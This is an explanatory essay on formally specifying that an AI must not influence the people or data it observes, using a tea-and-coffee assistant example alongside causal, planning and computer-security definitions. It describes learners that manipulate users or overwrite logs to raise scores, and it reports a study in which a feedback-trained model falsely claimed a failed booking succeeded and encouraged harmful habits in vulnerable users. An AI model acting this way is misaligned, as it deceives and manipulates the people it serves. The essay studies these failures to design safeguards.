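# How to state formally that an AI system must not influence what it observes

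## What the rule asks for, and why a learning system would break it

Many AI systems work by observing people. A recommender system picks posts for a news feed by predicting what a user will click, an assistant infers from someone's habits what they want, and a chatbot's developers may train it on user ratings. These systems can improve their results by understanding people better, but also by changing them so that they are easier to predict or please. The natural remedy is a rule that lets a system observe people but forbids it from influencing them. Computer security, causal inference and machine learning each have ways to state this rule precisely, but the different versions forbid different things.

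### An assistant that guesses drinks

Suppose an assistant works in many kitchens, and in each one it meets a person who prefers tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. It earns a point if it correctly predicts which drink the person takes. If it does nothing to influence them, people take what they prefer, and its best guess, tea, is right 60% of the time. The assistant can also put coffee on the counter before the person comes in, which leads three quarters of those who prefer tea to take coffee instead. People then take coffee with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85, so the guess "coffee" is right 85% of the time.

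| What the assistant does | Guess "tea" is right | Guess "coffee" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 60% | 40% |
| Puts coffee on the counter | 15% | 85% |

An assistant that learns by trial and error will tend towards the 85%. It puts coffee out in some kitchens and not in others, and it earns points faster where the coffee is out. Training then reinforces whatever it did before earning the points. It can learn to influence people this way without being programmed to and without any concept of influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same problem in content recommendation. A system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The score rewards both, although the designers wanted only better predictions.

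### The causal vocabulary

A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, which says how its causes and chance produce it. The kitchen has four that matter. Taste is tea or coffee, by chance. Action is whether the assistant puts coffee out. Choice is coffee if the person prefers coffee, or if coffee is on the counter and the person is among the three in four who give way; otherwise it is tea. The record, meaning the data about the person that reaches the assistant, is in the simplest case a copy of the choice. With arrows running from causes to effects, the model looks like this:

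taste → choice ← action

choice → record → score

The assistant keeps its guess to itself, so the guess enters the score and nothing else.

A policy is the system's complete rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The assistant observes nothing before it acts, so its simplest policies are the four cells of the table. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) has a richer example, in which a lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class before deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer's policy has to give a decision for every possible number of graduate students.

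An intervention, written do(action = coffee out), sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes and leaves the other equations unchanged. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. If coffee is on the counter and the person still takes tea, they must prefer tea, because every coffee drinker would have taken coffee. If somebody hands the person a cup of tea, written do(choice = tea), we learn nothing about their taste, so its probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

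A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this case, with the same chance events, had one thing been different. Suppose coffee was out and a person took it. Of every 100 people, 85 take coffee when it is out; 40 of those prefer it and 45 have switched. The probability that this person would still have taken coffee had the action been silent is therefore 40/85, about 47%. The plain intervention do(action = silent) gives 40% instead, because it describes someone whose choice has not been observed, rather than a person already seen taking coffee.

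A causal influence diagram is the same drawing with the decisions and utilities marked. A decision has no equation until someone supplies a policy, and a utility is a variable the system is supposed to maximise. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one for a feed in which posts shape a user's opinion, and posts and opinion determine clicks. Such a diagram shows what can affect what but contains no numbers, so the arrows are the same whether three quarters of tea drinkers switch or one in a thousand.

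### Five things that "do not disturb" can mean

The rule sounds like a single requirement. It is at least five:

- No effect on the person: they behave, think or feel as they would have done anyway.
- No effect on the record: the data that reaches the system is the same whatever the system does.
- No incentive to have an effect: the system cannot raise its score by means of influencing the person (the literature calls such an opening a control incentive).
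- No intention to have an effect: the system does not influence the person as a means to its score.
- No training signal from the effect: the training procedure never rewards or selects a system for what its outputs brought about.

Small changes to the kitchen pull these apart.

| Case | Affects the person | Affects the record | Incentive to affect the person | Intention | Training uses outcomes the system can affect |
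|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns by trial and error to put coffee out | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Learns by trial and error to overwrite the log with "coffee" | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Leaves coffee out while unpacking the shopping; its score comes from a taste questionnaire filled in beforehand | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Learns by trial and error, but never happens to try the coffee | no | no | yes | no | yes |
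| Learns from last year's log; a separate planning program then picks whichever action makes people most predictable | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The assistant that overwrites the log makes its guess right 100% of the time without changing what anyone drinks, so a rule that protects only the person does not forbid this. If the log records only "hot drink", an assistant can also change what people drink without changing the record, by putting coffee on the counter.

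Unpacking the shopping moves just as many people to coffee as scheming does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an incentive does not count such side effects. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish removing an incentive from prohibiting the behaviour. They often prefer removing the incentive, because a system with a reason to keep people's preferences fixed might also interfere with good arguments. How much protection this gives depends on the environment. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) simulates users who grow more interested in whatever a recommender shows them, and even a recommender that chose at random shifted their preferences.

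The assistant that never tries the coffee has not broken the rule, but it still has an incentive to. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that an incentive of this kind requires that the system can cause the event and that the event raises its reward. Both conditions hold here. The tea drinkers are undisturbed only because the assistant happens not to have tried the coffee, and it could do so in a longer training run.

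Intention is the hardest of the five to define. For Farquhar and colleagues, a system influences a variable intentionally if it has an incentive over that variable and does influence it. Their definition doesn't require looking inside the system, but it also counts an accident as intended whenever the accident happens to benefit the system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead look for a statistical signature: the system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. One coffee jar on one counter is no evidence of intention. But if an unaimed assistant would put coffee out on the toss of a coin, the chance of it doing so in all of twenty kitchens is about one in a million. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study with human participants, makes a related distinction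 by separately measuring whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed and how readily the model used manipulative methods.

The planning program in the last row shows what a rule about training cannot prevent. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that learns from a fixed body of data, with no feedback from the effects of its predictions. Such a predictor may still forecast consequences. When asked how often people would take coffee if it stood on the counter, it should answer 85%, because that is true and the predictor was not selected for making the answer true. But a planner can act on the honest answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees concern the predictor itself and do not stop anyone from building it into a system that pursues goals.

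### Why the rule is worth having

Much of the interest comes from the hope that machines can learn what people value by watching what they do. When the assistant stays silent, people choose the drink they prefer, so the log records their preferences exactly. But when coffee is on the counter, 45 of the 85 people logged as taking coffee prefer tea. An assistant that used this log to do the grocery shopping would buy the wrong drink for most of those 85 people.

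The problem is worse when the preferences themselves can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Once exposed, he becomes a believer and rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so over three or more steps it does best by converting him. Bob's later ratings are sincere, but they are not evidence that converting him was a good idea.

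Forecasts suffer in a different way. The move from 60% to 85% looks like progress, and a customer comparing two forecasting products on accuracy alone would buy the one with the coffee jar. Yet that product knows nothing more about people than its rival does. (Self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because somebody announced them, cause the same trouble without any jar.)

A system trained on user feedback can also learn to influence the users who give it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to claim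 that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage their habits, while giving the others proper advice. The researchers wrote the exploitable ratings into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how common such ratings are among real users. It does show that training can teach a model to exploit them even when only a small minority of users give them.

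Real people can be influenced. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed shifted the emotions people expressed, without persuasive content or direct conversation.

### Why the English sentence is not yet a specification

"Do not disturb the person" doesn't specify the protected variable, meaning the variable that must not be influenced. A rule that protects taste permits the coffee jar, because the model has no arrow from action to taste, but a rule that protects choice forbids it. There are many other candidates. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, work with a person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model can also be wrong. If weeks of coffee slowly turn tea drinkers into coffee drinkers, the model is missing an arrow from action to taste, and a rule that protects taste will permit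 actions it should forbid.

The sentence also doesn't say what to compare against. Influence has to be measured relative to a baseline, and the right baseline is disputed. Carroll and colleagues choose a system that does nothing. Under their definition, a policy influences a person if the person's preferences develop differently, in distribution, from how they would have developed under inaction. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, leaving the jar out raises coffee's share from 40% to 85%. But if a flatmate puts the coffee out every morning, the assistant changes nothing by leaving it there, and clearing it away counts as influence.

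Finally, the rule needs a tolerance. Carroll and colleagues' definition has none, since it counts any difference between the two distributions as influence. Suppose the assistant puts coffee out in a fraction p of the kitchens, and guesses coffee there and tea everywhere else. Coffee's share of all choices becomes 0.4 + 0.45p, and the assistant's accuracy becomes 0.6 + 0.25p. A tolerance of nine percentage points would permit p = 0.2, which raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. A system that maximises its score will use the whole allowance, whatever its size. A limit on averages also protects minorities poorly. If a system manipulates only 2% of its users, no overall proportion can move by more than two points, however badly those users fare.

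Forbidding all influence also has drawbacks. When Carroll and colleagues required that preferences develop exactly as they would have under inaction, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. People also want some influence from certain systems, such as a tutor or a collision alarm. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human sees, even when the human is playing optimally and otherwise equivalent actions without the interference are available.

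## Deciding what exactly must not be disturbed

A rule against all influence leaves an assistant almost nothing to do, so a workable rule has to protect only certain variables. The designer must choose those variables, tell the program how to find them in its data, and define what counts as changing them.

### What each choice permits

The table lists five things the assistant in the kitchen could do. It shows whether a rule would allow each one, depending on whether the rule protects the person's taste, their beliefs, their choice of drink, the camera image or the stored record. The answers are for a case where the log names the drink and nobody notices tampering with the camera or the log.

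| What the assistant does | Taste | Beliefs | Choice | Camera image | Stored record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts coffee out for one morning | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Puts coffee out for months, until some tea drinkers prefer it | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Says, falsely, that the tea has run out | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
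| Points the camera at a photograph of a coffee cup | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Overwrites the log | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |

Protecting the record forbids each of the five interferences on its own, but it can permit two together, because it constrains only what ends up in the log. For example, an assistant could put coffee out everywhere and then edit the entries so that 60% of them still read "tea". The edits cancel the coffee's effect on the log, so the rule permits the pair.

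A rule that protects people's beliefs forbids too much. Seeing the jar of coffee on the counter changes what a person believes, and so does hearing, truthfully, that the kettle is broken. Even asking someone what they like to drink changes what is on their mind. Protecting the other variables also forbids too much. A rule that protects choice stops the assistant from reordering tea when it runs out, and a rule that protects the camera image stops it from cleaning the lens.

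Most people would probably want to protect taste, but we can't measure it directly. Logs are easier to check, because a program can compare two of them entry by entry, but few people care about a log for its own sake.

### Pointing at a person with a program

All of this assumes that the program can tell which part of the world is the person. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to define a person mathematically from recorded data alone, in posts on his blog Ordinary Ideas. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) precisely defines a goal for an AI system, which is roughly whatever a certain person would settle on after thinking for a very long time in favourable surroundings. He believed this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling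 AI.

The definition needs a mathematical stand-in for the person. Christiano explained in a comment under a later forum post, *Human Minds are Fragile*, that his method was to put someone in a box, record everything that goes in and everything they do, and define the person as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, which *Complexity and Intelligence* defines as the size of the shortest program that produces a given pattern, with unlimited memory.

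Suppose a log of a thousand mornings records whether coffee was out, whether the person was late, and what they drank. A program that prints "tea" every time is short but gets some mornings wrong. A program that stores the whole list of drinks gets every morning right but needs about a thousand bits for the list. If the person takes tea except when coffee is out and they are late, a program that states this habit is both short and correct, so the definition selects it. The program also gives what the person would have drunk in situations that never happened, such as last Tuesday if the jar had been in the cupboard. A rule against influence needs that kind of answer, and the definition supplies it without using the words "person" or "taste".

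*Human Minds are Fragile* raises the objection that small physical changes, such as a dose of LSD or damage to one region of the brain, can alter a person's behaviour drastically. A program that is slightly wrong about a brain might therefore describe somebody quite different. Christiano replied that this makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong program makes bad predictions and the data soon rule it out. That is a good answer for errors that show up in the data, but it doesn't help with programs that reproduce the whole record for the wrong reason.

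One hazard of such definitions, which Christiano (2011) had already described in *Hazards for formal specifications*, is that the shortest program may describe the whole universe. Suppose, for illustration, that the habits and memories of one brain take a billion binary digits to write down, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe take ten thousand, and the camera's position in space and time takes another thousand. If the laws are deterministic, a program of eleven thousand digits can simulate everything and print what the camera recorded. For a long enough record, that program is the shortest. It contains the person, but also the camera, the assistant and every other kitchen, and nothing in it marks which part is the person. A rule against altering what the program describes would forbid everything. To use the program to work out what the person would have drunk without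 the jar, somebody would first have to find the person inside it, which was the original problem.

Another hazard is that the program may describe an agent that controls the data, because the definition picks out whatever produced the record. In a simple case, the assistant has overwritten every entry with "coffee". The shortest program then prints "coffee" over and over, so by this definition the person drinks nothing else, even though the assistant wrote those entries.

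Christiano later developed a stranger version, which concerns the Solomonoff prior. This prior weighs all possible programs, halving a program's weight for each additional binary digit, so a program ten digits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. Some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that somebody elsewhere is relying on the simplest program for a certain record. They could then reproduce that record accurately for years and change the output when it suits them. Past data cannot rule out such a program, because its output is correct until then. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* claims that a more general argument can replace the part about the prior. If so, choosing another measure of simplicity would not help. The scenario remains speculative, since no computer can search all programs, but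 an assistant that edits its own log is an ordinary engineering problem.

### Causal claims depend on the variables

The alternative is to name the variables by hand. Garrabrant (2021) points out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that Judea Pearl's causal methods, on which the diagrams in this field are based, can often infer from statistics which variables come before which others, but only after somebody has decided what the variables are. That decision also affects what counts as influence. In the kitchen example, the jar affects the variable "tea or coffee" but not the variable "hot drink or cold drink".

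One answer is to give every variable a procedure for observing it and a procedure for setting it. A tester can observe the choice by weighing the tea and the coffee before and after breakfast, and set it by handing the person a cup. Once everyone agrees on the procedures, whether one variable affects another is no longer a matter of viewpoint, because anybody who sets the one and measures the other will find the same frequencies. Taste can be observed, for example with a questionnaire, but nobody can set it directly. The rule doesn't require that, because testing whether the assistant's action affects taste only involves setting the action and observing the taste.

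The procedure for setting a variable has a difficulty, however, which *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated variables, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Omar does something that makes B equal 5 every time, but A then equals 1 every time. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again without changing A. He tries something else. This time B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

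Her prediction could not have failed, because she accepts an action as an intervention on B only if A stays the same. She then counts the unchanged A as evidence, although the test would have come out the same way if B had caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this reading, no experiment can refute any causal model that fits the data collected without intervening. They also prove that no way of matching real actions to interventions can both avoid this circularity and meet four conditions that each seem desirable. They examine five ways that avoid it, and each fails at least one of the conditions.

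A company could make Sofia's mistake with a rule that protects taste. Suppose its model has no arrow from choice to taste. Testers check this by stocking some kitchens with only coffee for three months, and the share of people who prefer coffee rises from 40% to 70%. The company replies that three months without tea is not an intervention on choice, because it evidently acted on taste directly. If the company can say this after seeing the result, no test could refute its claim to leave taste alone. A specification therefore has to list in advance which real actions count as setting which variable.

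### A definition of merely observing

Garrabrant's finite factored sets can express the difference between observing something and controlling it. A factored set is a list of possible worlds together with a way of splitting them into factors, such that picking one value for each factor singles out exactly one world. A small kitchen has four worlds:

| World | The person prefers | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
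| 0 | tea | stays silent |
| 1 | tea | puts coffee out |
| 2 | coffee | stays silent |
| 3 | coffee | puts coffee out |

Taste separates worlds 0 and 1 from worlds 2 and 3, and action separates worlds 0 and 2 from worlds 1 and 3. Fixing the value of both leaves a single world, so taste and action are factors. Two variables are orthogonal if they depend on no factor in common. Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent whatever probabilities the factors have. An agent counts as observing something only if its choice is independent of that thing.

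The assistant's action is orthogonal to taste but not to the drink. Suppose for simplicity that everyone who prefers tea gives way and takes coffee when it is out. The person then takes tea only in world 0, so the drink depends on both factors and shares one with the action. An assistant that acts before breakfast therefore doesn't merely observe what people drink. The action and the drink are also statistically dependent. If three quarters of tea drinkers give way, as before, and the assistant chooses its action by tossing a fair coin, coffee was on the counter for 68% of the people who took coffee and 20% of those who took tea.

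"Choice" here has to mean the policy, not the single action. Suppose people ask for a drink when they come downstairs, and the assistant then puts coffee out only for those who asked for tea. Its action depends on the request, but its policy was in place before anybody spoke and doesn't affect what they ask for, so the assistant counts as observing the request. It still changes what most of them drink. A designer can use the definition to check whether the system merely observes a particular variable, but other variables, such as the drink, need their own checks.

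Like an arrow in a causal diagram, the definition takes no account of how large an effect is.

The answer also depends on the factors. We can instead factor the same four worlds into taste and "fit", meaning whether the action matches the taste, which it does only in worlds 0 and 3. The action then depends on both factors, so it is no longer orthogonal to taste. Data can sometimes rule out one of the two descriptions, because factors must be statistically independent of each other. If the assistant puts coffee out 20% of the time, regardless of taste, its action fits 80% of tea drinkers and 20% of coffee drinkers, so taste and fit can't be the factors. But if it puts coffee out half the time, both figures are 50%, and the log is compatible with either description.

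### Why the limit cannot be zero

To say that a system only watches the world is to assume a clean boundary between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. An assistant in a kitchen has no such boundary, because it runs on a device in the same room as the person.

A device that draws five watts gives off 18 kilojoules of heat in an hour, enough to warm the air of a small kitchen by about half a degree if none of it escaped. It may also hum, and it takes electricity from the same supply as the kettle. These effects depend on what the assistant decides, since different computations use different amounts of power. Engineers can even out the power use, but they can't make the difference exactly zero.

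Small effects can also grow. A hum that delays someone by a second may make them miss a bus. A disturbance that starts at a billionth of the size of the thing it disturbs, and doubles every day, is as large as that thing after thirty days. A rule that demanded no physical difference would forbid every system, including one that only records.

Most of this is harmless, because nobody is directing it. A missed bus changes what somebody drinks on a particular morning, but it is as likely to replace tea with coffee as the reverse, and over a year the frequencies hardly change. This suggests writing the rule for frequencies instead of single events, with a tolerance for small changes.

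The tolerance has to apply to a stated period. A limit of 0.1 percentage points a day allows a shift of 36.5 points in a year if every push goes the same way, which would take coffee's share from 40% to 76.5%. The tolerance should also be large enough to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points from 40% at the conventional 5% significance level, a tester would need about 3.8 million observed choices with the assistant active and as many without it.

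### What an optimiser can do below the chosen level

If the description of what must not change is coarse, the assistant can influence people even under a tolerance of zero. Suppose the rule requires coffee's share of all drinks to stay at exactly 40%. Suppose also that a jar of coffee on the counter gets three quarters of tea drinkers to switch, and a jar of tea does the same to coffee drinkers. If the assistant puts coffee out in 40% of kitchens and tea in the other 60%, coffee's share stays at 40% even though many people have switched drinks.

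| Jar on the counter | Share of kitchens | People who take coffee | Best guess | Guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 40% | 85% | coffee | 85% |
| Tea | 60% | 10% | tea | 90% |
| All kitchens | 100% | 40% | | 88% |

Coffee's share is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.40, the same as when the assistant stayed silent. But accuracy has risen from 60% to 88%, which beats the 85% that the assistant could reach with coffee alone and no rule. Out of every hundred people, 18 have switched from tea to coffee and 18 from coffee to tea, so more than a third are drinking something they don't prefer. The rule permits this because it protects only coffee's overall share.

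The designer could respond by protecting each person's own probability of taking coffee. This rule forbids both jars but still lets the assistant change how strong the coffee is, when people drink it, or how much they like it. Suppose liking for tea runs from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 counts as preferring tea. An assistant that lowers someone's liking from 90 to 51 leaves their recorded preference unchanged, but a drop of one more point would change it.

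Formal proof does not remove the problem. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, which discusses a proposal to have AI systems prove that their programs meet a specification, observes that even when the proof is correct, things can go wrong through anything the formal model leaves out. Optimisers do exploit such omissions. In one experiment, engineers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal, and some of the winning circuits turned out to be radios that picked up signals from nearby computers. The engineers had scored the output without thinking of the room as part of the circuit. An assistant told to leave the drinks alone could likewise warm the kitchen, if warm rooms make people more predictable. Adding temperature to the protected variables would close that route but could leave others open, such as the lighting.

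## Writing the rule as a property of plans and programs

Once the designer has chosen the protected variables, the program needs a test it can apply to its own actions. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives such a test for planning software. Such a planner receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It ignores anything the goal leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup.

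### A constraint on plans

The constraint dont-disturb(C) protects a logical sentence C, which may contain variables. A plan satisfies it if every instance of C that is true at the start is still true after each action. If W₀ describes the starting situation, Wⱼ describes the situation after the j-th action, and θ is a way of filling in the variables, then for every j and θ:

if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ

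To protect files, a designer can set C to "f is on the backup tape, or f exists", which lets the planner delete only files that are on tape. For the kitchen, the designer could write dont-disturb(p prefers tea) and dont-disturb(p prefers coffee). Together, these constraints stop the assistant from changing anyone's preference in either direction.

The constraints depend only on what is true at the start, so the assistant does not have to win back a tea drinker who switched to coffee last year. It also follows that the constraints can never contradict each other, since a plan with no actions satisfies all of them.

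Before the planner adds an action, it checks whether any of the action's effects could make a protected sentence false. Deleting paper.tex, for instance, would break the file constraint unless the file is on tape. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four ways to respond:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing that matters.
- Confront: the action has this effect only under some condition, and the planner makes sure the condition doesn't hold.
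- Evade: the planner makes another part of the protected sentence true, here by copying the file to tape.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another.

Since paper.tex exists and deletion always removes it, the planner must either back up the file or refuse. Each check is fast because the work grows only with the number of effects times the length of the constraint. The constraint overrides the goal, so an agent that cannot find a safe plan should not carry out the order.

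Weld and Etzioni's other constraint, restore(C), is weaker because it requires only that C be true again when the plan ends, and it doesn't apply if it conflicts with the goal. This suits an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them and compresses them again afterwards. But it gives people little protection, since an assistant under the constraint "restore the jar to the cupboard" could put coffee out every morning for a month, collect its points, and put the jar away on the last day.

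Even dont-disturb relies on assumptions that fit files better than people. The planner must know the starting situation completely, nobody else may change anything, and every action must have predictable effects that are all listed in its description. If the description of "put coffee out" lists only "the jar is on the counter", the planner will approve the action despite a constraint that protects what people drink. People also change for their own reasons, so the starting situation is a poor reference point over months. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open problem was to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

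### Deleting one party's actions

Computer security has a definition that doesn't need a list of effects. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted to state exactly when one group of users cannot pass information to another. They model a system as a machine with a state. Users give commands, which change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on it. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence of commands w and every user u in G′:

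output to u after w = output to u after w with G's commands deleted

SRI, the research institute where both worked, puts the idea more simply: nothing one party does can influence what the other party sees later.

For our rule, G is the assistant and its actions are the commands. The output is whatever the designer wants to protect, such as the log entry, the drink the person takes, or what reaches their eyes and ears. We can treat a person as part of the machine because Goguen and Meseguer meant their approach to cover systems with manual components, and even entirely manual ones. They call a group "invisible" if it interferes with nobody outside it, because its members can see without being seen. An assistant that only observes should be invisible in this sense.

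On a morning when the person prefers tea but would give way to the assistant, they drink coffee if the assistant's command is in the sequence and tea if it is deleted, so the assistant interferes. For machines that involve chance, *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) uses a probabilistic version, which requires the probabilities of the outputs to stay the same. The kitchen example fails this test too, because the command raises the probability of coffee from 40% to 85%. In other cases, effects on individuals can cancel out, leaving the probabilities unchanged.

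The definition covers effects that nobody thought to list, provided the model of the machine contains them. Goguen and Meseguer note that users can presumably also get information outside the system, but their model doesn't describe it. The warmth and hum of the assistant's device are examples of effects outside the system.

### Why a single run cannot show a violation

Suppose the log shows that a jar of coffee was set out on Tuesday and that the person took coffee. They may have switched from tea because the jar was there, or they may have wanted coffee anyway. We could find out only by rerunning the same morning with the same person and no jar.

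*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) generalizes this distinction. Some rules apply to one run at a time. If a program must never write to the network after reading a file, a single log in which it does so proves a violation. But whether non-interference permits a run depends on what happens in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule a hyperproperty. Formally, an ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each of which is itself a set of runs. A monitor therefore cannot detect interference by watching the kitchen for a forbidden event, because no single event proves a violation.

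Some versions of non-interference compare only which outputs are possible. These are too weak for the kitchen example, where the jar satisfies them because both tea and coffee are possible with or without it.

Another weakness of such versions is that proving a design safe doesn't prove that the finished program is safe. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy. A programmer could then implement it by always printing the secret, which the design allows but the policy forbids. A kitchen design might similarly allow the log to read "tea", "coffee" or whichever drink the assistant put out.

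### What software can check

Ordinary logics for describing how systems behave over time refer to one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) proposes logics that can refer to several, including HyperLTL. In HyperLTL, a designer can write that for any two runs, if the person's inputs are always the same, the record is always the same. One way to check this is self-composition, in which the checker runs two copies of the system side by side, with the same inputs from the person but different commands from the assistant. The requirement that the two records never differ is then an ordinary property of a single run of the combined system. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends self-composition to a larger class of properties.

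No method can decide for every program whether it interferes. For any program P, we can write an assistant that runs P and puts coffee out once P stops. This assistant interferes if and only if P eventually stops. A method that decided interference for every program could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For a machine with finite memory, a checker can in principle try every state, but each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states.

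Type systems avoid the problem by checking a stricter condition that can be checked from the program text alone. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) laid the groundwork for certifying programs automatically in this way. In a simple version, every variable has a label, "assistant" or "person". The program may not compute a "person" variable from an "assistant" variable or set a "person" variable inside a branch whose condition uses an "assistant" variable. In the examples below, *jar* is labelled "assistant" and the other variables are labelled "person". Coffee counts as 1 and tea as 0, *jar* is 1 if the coffee is out, and *answer* comes from a questionnaire that the person filled in beforehand.

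| Line of the program | Can the jar affect the record? | Type checker |
|---|---|---|
| record := answer | no | accepts |
| record := jar | yes | rejects |
| if jar = 1 then record := 1, else record := 0 | yes | rejects |
| record := answer + 0 × jar | no | rejects |
| record := drink | yes, through the person | accepts |

The fourth line is harmless, but the checker rejects it because *jar* appears in the formula. Passing the check is sufficient but not necessary for non-interference inside the program. The last line is a more serious problem because the influence runs from the jar to the person and back into the program, and the checker analyzes only the program. It can stop an assistant from overwriting the log, but it can't detect how coffee on the counter affects people.

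### Non-interference is the absence of a causal effect

Nobody has the source code of a person, but we can still observe what people do when the assistant acts differently. Tschantz and colleagues prove a theorem that justifies this approach. A system has probabilistic interference if and only if, for some fixed sequence of the protected party's inputs, the other party's inputs have a causal effect on the protected party's outputs. In the kitchen, this means that there are two actions a and a′ for which

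P(drink | do(action = a)) ≠ P(drink | do(action = a′))

while the person's side of the inputs stays the same in both. The probabilities of coffee are 0.85 and 0.40, so the assistant interferes.

The proof turns the machine into a causal model with a variable for each input and each output at each moment. The machine's rules become the model's equations. Giving the machine a different command is then the same as setting the command variable directly. Both definitions compare the same probabilities, so they always agree.

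The theorem lets a designer apply a standard from computer security to systems whose workings are hidden. Tschantz and colleagues wanted to find out how Google uses information about visitors to choose advertisements, without access to Google's programs. They also prove that no outside test can establish interference or its absence with certainty, since a system that ignores its inputs might have produced the same outputs by coincidence. Testers therefore have to rely on statistical experiments.

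Whether a system interferes with a person depends on what counts as part of the system. Tschantz and colleagues describe a case in which Google passes information to an advertiser, who then changes what it submits to Google, which changes the advertisements the visitor sees. Google and the advertiser together interfere with the visitor, although Google alone may not. An assistant could similarly add coffee to a shared shopping list, so that a flatmate buys it and leaves it on the counter. A test that holds the contents of the counter fixed would find no effect. To protect the person, the test should count the flatmate as part of the system, because the person ends up drinking the coffee whether the assistant or the flatmate puts it there.

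A test can also miss an assistant's influence if it varies only the data the assistant receives. Suppose the assistant's program puts coffee out every morning regardless of that data. Changing the data then has no effect, so the assistant passes. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean concludes that a proper treatment of causes has to count programs among a system's inputs. In the coffee example, this means comparing one policy with another.

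### Measuring influence in bits

Since the limit cannot be zero in practice, designers need a measure of how much the assistant interferes. One candidate is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the drink. If the probability of coffee is p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit when tea and coffee are equally likely and 0 when the drink is certain. Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether to stay silent or put coffee out:

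- Without knowing the action, the probability of coffee is ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.625, and H(0.625) = 0.954.
- Knowing the action, the uncertainty is H(0.40) = 0.971 on silent mornings and H(0.85) = 0.610 on the others, or 0.790 on average.
- The action therefore carries 0.954 − 0.790 = 0.164 bits about the choice.

Complete control over a choice between two drinks would be 1 bit. The measure also detects the trick of putting coffee out in 40% of kitchens and tea in the other 60%, which leaves coffee's overall share at 40%. In that case, the action carries about 0.45 bits.

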